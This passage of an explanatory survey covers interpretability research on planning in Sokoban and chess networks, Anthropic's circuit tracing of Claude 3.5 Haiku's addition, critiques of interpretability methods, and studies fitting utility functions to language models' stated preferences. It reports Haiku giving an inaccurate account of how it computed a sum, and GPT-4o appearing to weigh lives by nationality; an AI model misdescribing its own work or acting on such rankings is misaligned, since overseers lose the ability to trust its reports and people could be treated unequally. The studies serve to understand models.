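A wall produces a negative value in the channel. The same kernels carry this value back along the path, erasing the last few steps so that another route can replace them. If two routes from a box remain, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is active. When the researchers removed the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

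They also tested whether the network needs the path channels to solve levels. Erasing what all 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

The account also correctly predicted behavior in new conditions. If kernels extend paths, stronger kernels should support longer paths. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying those kernels by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

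Taufeeque and colleagues argue that earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because they also drew on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their own figures support a milder conclusion. Changing the box channels directly made the agent take a different action in 86.3 per cent of attempts, and using probes for box movements did so in 82.5 per cent. The difference was much larger for the agent's own movements, at 53.2 per cent for direct changes and 20.7 per cent for probes. The explanation is also incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear interpretation, but the main mechanisms did appear in four other networks that the researchers trained separately.

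### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program that works through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone. The network takes in a position and produces a move in one pass through its 15 layers.

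The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice to move the knight to g6.

The researchers used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied the activations for a single square from that run into a run on the original position and measured how far the correct move's probability fell. When they copied the square where the third move would land, the effect was typically equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect among squares not directly involved was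 much smaller.

The network also has attention heads, which transfer information between squares. One head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting the strength of that link to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, made the network substantially less likely to choose the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

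Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle, so their results could not show whether the network compares one line with another. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines and alternative lines. Patching showed effects from the third, fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was close to the limit and was hard to decode with probes. The results also varied widely with the type of position, and the link Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when checkmate was near.

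To study alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square for the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests that what happens later in each line affects the choice between them. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

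Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. The network may not use that information, or it may use it in a way that patching misses. Decoding a future move is therefore weaker evidence of planning than showing that removing it changes the network's decision.

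### When the network finds the move and plays another

A plan can also influence a decision without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at each layer of Leela's network and read off the move it would have made if it had stopped there. In some puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which led to checkmate.

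The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these positions. Probes could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles, and cutting the link back from its square still reduced the correct move's probability. The correct line usually involved sacrificing a piece, but the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues proposed that the last layers favour cautious play strongly enough to override the look-ahead. They tested this by changing activations late in the network to reduce the importance of the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. But in a general set of puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of the ones that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than restore moves the network had already found. The experiment is good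 evidence that caution matters in these positions, but it doesn't establish that caution caused every override.

### How much of "it plans" is established

Evidence from the Sokoban networks strongly supports two parts of Bush and colleagues' definition. The networks form routes several moves long, and changing those routes changes what the agent does.

It is less certain whether the network evaluates routes. Walls can eliminate a route, and competing routes suppress each other, so the network does more than draw the first path available. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels record a route's length, even though every extra step reduces the agent's reward. Shorter routes tend to win because their two ends meet sooner. The result resembles a comparison of lengths, but the network need not calculate any. The researchers nevertheless liken the channels to a value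 function, a measure of how good each action is, and say that the network pursues a learned goal. That is a further claim, and inferring goals from behaviour raises its own problems.

In chess, the evidence supports the claim that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions. The evidence that it compares different lines of play is weaker, and nobody has shown that it searches systematically through the possibilities. Most of the experiments also used puzzles chosen because looking ahead would help, so they don't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

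Researchers have mostly had to infer human planning from behavior. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied people playing a game in which the aim is to get four pieces in a row. Their model scores positions by simple features and searches through promising continuations. They fitted it to people's moves and used its search depth to estimate how far ahead each player planned. Stronger players planned further ahead. The researchers then checked the model's predictions against response times and eye movements.

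Those checks make the account more credible than a good fit to moves alone would, but it is still a surrogate model that does the search. Nobody has edited a player's intended fourth move and seen the first one change. The depths are also not directly comparable, because the human figure is how far a fitted model searches, while Cruz's seven moves are the furthest ahead that tests could still detect an influence inside the network.

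## How Claude adds two numbers: tracing a sum through a simplified copy of the network

Sokoban and chess networks keep separate activations for each square of the board, which helped researchers search them for plans. A language model has no comparable layout. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and the MLP layers between them use artificial neurons to process the information at each token. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a reader can learn very little from a list of active neurons.

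In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published circuit tracing, a method that replaces those neurons with units that people can label. The result is a surrogate that imitates the network's internal activations, whereas ProPublica had only final scores to work from. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Newer models may add differently.

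### Building a readable copy

The labelled units are called *features*. Each feature turns the activations at one layer into a single number, which is zero unless a particular pattern is present, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6. Researchers name a feature by reading passages that activate it.

The features belong to a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*. Anthropic ran a large amount of text through Claude, recorded what went into and came out of each MLP layer, and trained the transcoder to predict the outputs. A feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. Training makes this total as small as possible:

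Σ (actual output − predicted output)² + penalty for active features

Without the penalty, the transcoder could use thousands of features at once, and nobody could follow the result. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. This was a demanding test, because they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Haiku was harder to copy, with an error of 21.7 per cent in the reconstructed activations, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

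Because the copy is wrong half the time, it can't reliably explain any particular answer. The researchers therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt, adding an *error term* wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's. If a layer's true output is 10 and the features supply 8, the error term supplies the other 2. They also freeze attention, so that each token draws on the others exactly as it did in the original run. These steps guarantee that the local model reproduces Claude's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that it works the same way. Researchers also can't interpret the error terms.

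### From features to a graph

An *attribution graph* shows how the local replacement model reached one output. Its points are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Arrows join them, and an arrow from one feature to another has a value:

contribution = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

A feature's input is the sum of the contributions that arrive at it. If the contributions from three arrows are 4, 2 and −1, the input is 5, and the feature becomes active when 5 is above its threshold. This is a weighted sum like the formula for the flats, but it holds for only one prompt.

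Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential parts, typically cutting the number of points by a factor of ten and losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

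Frozen attention accounts for some of the failures. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on that option, but it could not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended mainly on attention, which the method holds fixed. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals. Almost every point on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

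### Two paths to 95

Addition is a much better subject because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly which sums activate each feature. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows two main paths.

| Path | Reads from the prompt | Combines | Concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | one number near 36, one near 60 | "near 36 plus near 60" | the sum is near 92 |
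| Last digit | one number ends in 6, one in 9 | "6 plus 9" | the sum ends in 5 |

Sums ending in 5 include 85, 95 and 105, and only 95 is close to 92. The estimate can be quite rough, since anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. (Ameisen and colleagues divide the size path further, into a rough estimate and a finer one.)

The third column contains lookup table features, which the network needs because it cannot recognise a sum in one step. A feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Suppose a feature should be active when the sum is 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and at no other time. The inputs for those two problems have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, even though neither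 of those sums is 5. The network therefore first has to recognise particular combinations, such as 6 with 9, and then pool the ones that give the same result.

Many people also know the one-digit sums by heart. But the method taught in schools, which is to add the units, carry a ten if necessary and then add the tens, involves no estimate of the whole sum.

### Interventions on the sum

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. For one group of features at a time, they reversed the sign of the activations and let the model finish.

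Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as expected if the last digit came from 9 + 9 and the size had not changed. By the same logic, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. Suppressing the size features on either number weakened the size estimate but didn't affect the last-digit path.

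The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a list of academic references containing volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is impressive evidence because nobody had trained the feature specifically for addition, and it had the predicted effect in a very different context.

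The tests are limited because the researchers usually changed several features together and reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for the next step than for a long chain of steps. The cross-layer transcoder also shortens some processes. For a question about Copenhagen, it showed one step where a transcoder built layer by layer showed seven successive steps.

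The label given to a feature can also be wrong. The researchers first looked only at samples of text and mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the second fits 37 + 58. The researchers found the mistake by looking at the full set of 10,000 sums, a complete check that few other subjects allow.

### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before and no sign of this procedure. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations people write, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its parameters produced correct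 answers.

The reply was partly right, since the model does combine 6 with 9, but it is doubtful that the model carries the 1. The most striking interventions are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. Someone using the school method would also go from 95 to 98, or from 1995 to 1998, if a 9 replaced the 6. A more revealing test would replace "6 plus 9" with "2 plus 3", which also ends in 5 but carries nothing. The school method would then give 85, while the two-path account predicts 95.

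The size path is the evidence against the model's account. It contains an estimate of the whole sum that affects the answer, but the model's reply doesn't mention it. Because the graph has error terms and frozen attention, it can't rule out carrying somewhere in the network, but it does show that the model doesn't rely on carrying alone. One sum isn't enough to show how accurately models describe themselves in general.

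### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which ran a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for how many there were, found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks can go wrong in similar ways, and that a network with random parameters can be used to test them as the salmon tested the brain analysis. Such a network has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism a method finds in it isn't real.

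In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell from the activations of BERT, an older language model, whether sentences from film reviews were favourable. At every layer the probes did far better than guessing, which would normally count as a finding. But when the researchers trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters, the probes on the real model did not do significantly better than these at any layer. The words of a review already carry a good deal of information about its verdict, and a probe can pick up some of it even after random processing.

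The comparison gives a simple significance test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below the usual limit of 0.05. Some findings pass this test. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies in BERT's middle layers, and probes for the location of places did so in the later layers of Pythia-160m, another language model.

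Readable features are also weak evidence by themselves. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders, which are similar to Anthropic's transcoders, produced apparently meaningful features from random networks. The evidence in the addition case is stronger, because changing the features changed Haiku's answers in ways the graph had mostly predicted.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The dead salmon was an example of estimation error, which covers uncorrected statistical tests and results that change with the sample or the random starting point. The paper distinguishes it from three other failures. In misspecification, even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear surrogate cannot follow a curved relationship. Sometimes the measurement does not match the claim, for example when a probe can read a piece of information and the researcher concludes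 that the network uses it. (The paper also cites findings from 2026 about models that reason in activations instead of words. Their intermediate "thoughts" often turned out not to cause the answers.)

The remaining failure is *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, a researcher who saw only the original 36 pairs could not tell the adding program from the tie-break program. The paper describes this as the deepest of the four failures, and comparison with random networks does not solve it.

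The paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate that answers a stated set of questions. Researchers should state which questions they are asking, what kinds of explanation they will accept and how they will measure error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves that error.

A tiny network from the paper's appendix shows how the questions matter. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The last three columns represent explanations that keep only A, only B, or both, and treat any missing unit as 0.

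| Question | Network | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 0, and we set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X is 0, and we set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who asks only the first two questions cannot choose between the explanations. Preferring the simplest one doesn't help here, because it rules out the correct answer and still leaves A and B tied. The two interventions show which explanation is correct. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, because a spare route may be active in some contexts and idle in others.

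### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how bad the problem can get in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

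The network was small enough for the researchers to try every *circuit*, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, or ways to assign logical operations to its neurons, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different arrangements.

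Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same parameters. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy results may not apply to such models, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale should show why. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone.

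### When the translation does the work

The tests with candidate algorithms rely on *causal abstraction*, in which an algorithm describes a network if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations. For example, a sentence might introduce Juana and Kristi and end with "Kristi gave it to". An algorithm could complete it by storing whether the giver was named first or second and then outputting the other name. Here it stores "second" and outputs "Juana". If we overwrite that value with "first", it outputs "Kristi".

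To run the same test on a network, researchers need an *alignment map*, which translates activations into a form where one part stands for the note. They take that part from a run on a sentence where the first person is the giver, put it into the current run, translate the result back into activations, and check whether the network outputs "Kristi".

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that the test is worthless if the map is flexible enough. They used a neural network as the map and got a perfect score from language models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The most important assumption is that the activations at each layer still distinguish every possible input. A powerful map can then in effect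 recover the input, work out the algorithm's answer and choose activations that produce it, so a perfect score can reflect computation done by the map rather than the network.

Linear maps, which can only combine activations in weighted sums, scored nearly perfectly only after the model had finished training, and their scores rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task. This makes a simple map a more informative test. But it can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and there is good evidence that networks sometimes store information this way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

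Circuit tracing also assumes that features combine in simple ways, so it faces this dilemma. But Anthropic trained the transcoder to reproduce activations in general, without giving it an algorithm for addition to match, and the researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. Haiku's answer of 98 is therefore better evidence than a perfect score from a map trained to get one.

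### How much uniqueness an explanation needs

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation only has to answer the questions researchers ask. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. On this view, if two incompatible circuits are equally good for predicting and controlling a network, someone who wants to predict and control it can use either. *Dead Salmons* largely agrees, provided that researchers state their questions first and report all the explanations that do equally well. Realists, who think a network carries out one particular algorithm, still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

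The reply works well for some questions about Haiku. The two-path account is good enough to predict that disturbing the last digit will leave the size of the answer roughly right. Whether the model carries the one is a question about the process, but researchers can answer it without a unique explanation of everything, as long as every explanation that fits the evidence implies the same answer about carrying. In the tiny network with A and B, for example, the output copies the input under all three explanations, although the route differs. Nobody could list every explanation that fits the evidence for a model of Haiku's size, so researchers have to think of specific rivals and test those.

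Anthropic has released open-source tracing tools, so more people can now trace models this way. Neuronpedia, a website for examining the insides of language models, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups. A full comparison with random networks would still take a lot of computing time, because each random copy needs its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a model with two billion parameters takes about 210 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. Training transcoders for twenty random copies, the fewest that could give a p-value below 0.05, would take about 4,200 hours.

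## Utility functions fitted to what language models say they prefer

When researchers ask a language model whether it would rather receive a kayak or a horse, there is no right answer to check its reply against, as there was for the researchers who traced how Claude adds numbers. Researchers studying preferences can only collect many of the model's choices and see what pattern they form.

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report when asked, from *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from what people do. Someone may say they prefer fruit to cake but buy cake every day. Economists try to summarise either kind with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a finite list of outcomes, this is possible if the chooser can compare any two (a tie counts as an answer) and the preferences are *transitive*,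 meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function fits, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utility functions to the stated preferences of language models and concluded that the models have value systems. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, led the team.

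### From forced choices to a scale

The researchers wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". A prompt presented two of them as options A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. They usually ran each prompt ten times, then swapped the two options and pooled the answers. They did this with 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (An appendix lists 33 models.)

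Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about each one. A program therefore chose which pairs to ask about, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

The researchers turned the answers into utilities with a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's value varies from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each comparison draws a value for both outcomes, and the higher one wins. The chance of choosing x over y is then

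P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71. About 76 per cent of the curve lies below that point, so the model should choose the first outcome 76 per cent of the time. With variances of 4, the same difference in means gives only 64 per cent.

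The computer looks for the means and variances that best fit the recorded answers. The method resembles the logistic regression used for the flats, but it gives every outcome its own mean, so it doesn't assume that an outcome's value is a sum of weighted attributes.

### Coherence and model size

Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, gave more decisive answers. The fitted utilities also predicted these models' choices better on pairs left out of the fitting, and cycles were rarer. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

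The researchers also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the network's activations while the network processed only that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers.

The researchers also tested lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. People often depart from that theory in ways that prospect theory tries to describe. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

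The most startling results were "exchange rates" between human lives. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted a curve to each country's utilities for different numbers of lives N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves had equal utility. A modest difference in utility can produce a large ratio between these numbers. For example, if a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first country has the same utility as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

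Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". They proposed *utility engineering*, a research programme for measuring and changing these utilities. In a first attempt at changing them, they trained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

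### What a coherent ranking leaves open

A program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically would pick an asteroid striking the Earth ("An asteroid impacts Earth…") over a fall in poverty ("Global poverty rates decline…"). Its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would fit them perfectly, but nobody would conclude that the program wants an asteroid strike. Coherent choices are evidence of a stable ranking, but a system can have a stable ranking without any tendency to bring about the outcomes at the top.

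The language models' rankings are less arbitrary than this one, which would fail the lottery test. But a model could give sensible, consistent answers because it has learned which answers people expect from a helpful assistant. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and they suspect this is because their training data overlaps.

Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to say whose preferences a fitted utility function represents. They had a language model play various American politicians while answering similar questions, then fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at .98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only .13. One network can evidently produce very different rankings depending on the role it is given. Its ranking without instructions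 may belong to the assistant role it learned in training, and could change when a prompt assigns another role.

The probes also do not show that the network uses the utilities they read from its activations. They improve with model size, which is some evidence that they detect something learned. Bush and colleagues altered the Sokoban agent's activations to see whether its routes changed, but Mazeika and colleagues left that kind of intervention to future work.

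### Wording and option order

The ranking could depend on how the researchers phrased the questions. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request, replacing the labels A and B, and placing the questions after long passages of software code. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated, so for these two models the broad ranking doesn't depend on one wording. But even with a high correlation across many outcomes, the models could still have changed their choices between outcomes that are close in value.

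The order of the options had a more obvious effect. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and chose the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that answering "A" every time is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Pooling the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and they report that the fitted utilities then predict choices much better.

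That improvement fits their explanation, but it would also occur if the model were biased towards the letter A. Such a bias would decide close comparisons and have no visible effect on the others, as happened with the car. In that case, an even split might hide a real but weak preference.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, instead use the scores, called logits, that a language model computes for each possible next token. At the standard sampling setting, the difference between the scores for A and B determines the chance of answering A by the same formula as for the two flats. Economists who model noisy human choices this way have to infer the scores, but anyone running an open model can read them. The formula holds for every prompt by construction, so it isn't evidence of a preference. Researchers still have to test whether the scores remain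 consistent from one prompt to another.

Suppose a model scores the car 1 point above the money and adds 3 points to whichever option is labelled A. If the car is option A, it leads by 4 points, and the model chooses it 98 per cent of the time. If the car is option B, it trails by 2 points, and the model chooses it 12 per cent of the time. Pooling the answers from both orders gives the car 55 per cent, which looks like near-indifference. Averaging the car's advantage in the two orders, 4 and −2, recovers the original 1 point, which corresponds to choosing the car 73 per cent of the time.

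Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. When the two portfolios were identical, an unbiased model would have split its probability equally between the two answer letters. On an index where 1 means an equal split and 0 means that one letter gets all the probability, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. The researchers consider this harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way, but a bias that strong could also decide between different portfolios of nearly equal value.

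After correction for position, the models always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Their choices were transitive in 86 to 100 per cent of the scored sets of three, depending on the model.

The models did much worse on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that adding a third option shouldn't change the odds between the first two. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both existing ones. They scored the change on an index where 1 means the odds stayed the same, and the models' averages ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. A score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 means they changed by about 17 per cent. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't.

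### Why rankings can be coherent when amounts are not

Suppose a model judges that B is worth $10 more than A, that C is worth $10 more than B, and that C is worth $50 more than A. These answers give a transitive ranking, with C first and A last. But no set of dollar values fits all three answers, because the first two imply that C is worth $20 more than A.

Any numbers in the right order can represent a ranking, so an error matters only if it reverses the order of two outcomes. If outcomes are $10 apart, each value can be off by $4 without changing their order. Numerical judgements are a much harder test because they have to agree in both the size and direction of every difference.

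In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models judged the preferences of a described person, as a shopping assistant might, so the results don't directly concern any preferences the models themselves may have. Each prompt described what the person wanted from a flight, a flat or a hotel room. Some questions asked for the most that person would pay for an item. Others presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

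If the answers come from one utility function, the two types of question must agree. Suppose the person would pay up to $200 for a room priced at $150 and up to $260 for a room priced at $180. The first offer is worth $50 more than it costs and the second $80 more, so the second room's price could rise by $30 before the person became indifferent between them. If the model answers $10 instead, it still ranks the second offer higher, but its answer is inconsistent with the $30 difference.

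The researchers asked every question 15 times and compared the average answers, so that random variation in single answers would not count as inconsistency. They divided the questions into nine groups, each with its own description of a person. For five models, no single utility function fitted the answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, none fitted in four of the nine groups. The best-fitting utility function typically missed the average answers by 2 to 6 per cent of the listed prices for flights and flats, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

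The two types of question gave amounts that differed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, but they clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 13 per cent.

People may do no better, though Ford and colleagues did not ask human subjects the same questions. They note that a question's framing affects how much people say they would pay, and they cite research in which human choices form cycles mainly among options of nearly equal value. The test also assumes that a person's budget and wealth don't affect how they trade money against an item.

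*Utility Engineering* tests how language models rank outcomes more thoroughly than how much they value each one. When Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities on new pairs, they counted only whether the utilities predicted the more frequent choice. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 1. The Thurstonian model predicts that a language model will choose A over B 76 per cent of the time, B over C 76 per cent and A over C 92 per cent. If the language model actually chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time, the prediction would still count as correct. The lottery tests do depend on the sizes of the utilities, and larger models did better on them. But an exchange rate of ten lives to one depends heavily on those sizes, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the ranking.

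### Offering preferred outcomes as prizes

Even a precise and stable utility function might describe only how a model answers questions about preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models do better work when the reward is an outcome they ranked highly.

They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were either political policies or numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species. The models' rankings were highly coherent. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices on pairs left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and outcome type.

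Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every comparison, the model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking as the prize and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the prizes, compared each pair in both orders and judged which piece was better.

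The researchers also needed to know whether the models could do better work and whether the judges would notice. So they compared ordinary prompts with prompts that urged the model to do its best, and tried two other changes.

| Comparison | Share won by the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| Exhortation against ordinary prompt | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
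| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

Preferred prizes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while exhortation improved the work in 25. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between prizes, and the percentages exclude ties. Excluding them cannot have hidden an advantage for the preferred prizes, because it makes any advantage look larger.

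Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. A larger difference in utility between the prizes did not reliably produce a larger difference in quality. Preferred prizes also did not raise quality above that of the ordinary prompt, although exhortation had easily done so, which shows that the models had room to improve. Letting the models reason before writing an essay did not help either. The models solved 57.7 per cent of a set of programming problems with a preferred prize, 59.5 per cent with a dispreferred one and 57.3 per cent with none.

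The experiment rules out a large average effect of these prizes on these four kinds of work. A small effect is still possible, especially for the grant summaries, where the preferred side won 53.8 per cent and the interval extends to 58.3. The experiment did not include the most capable models available, because of the cost.

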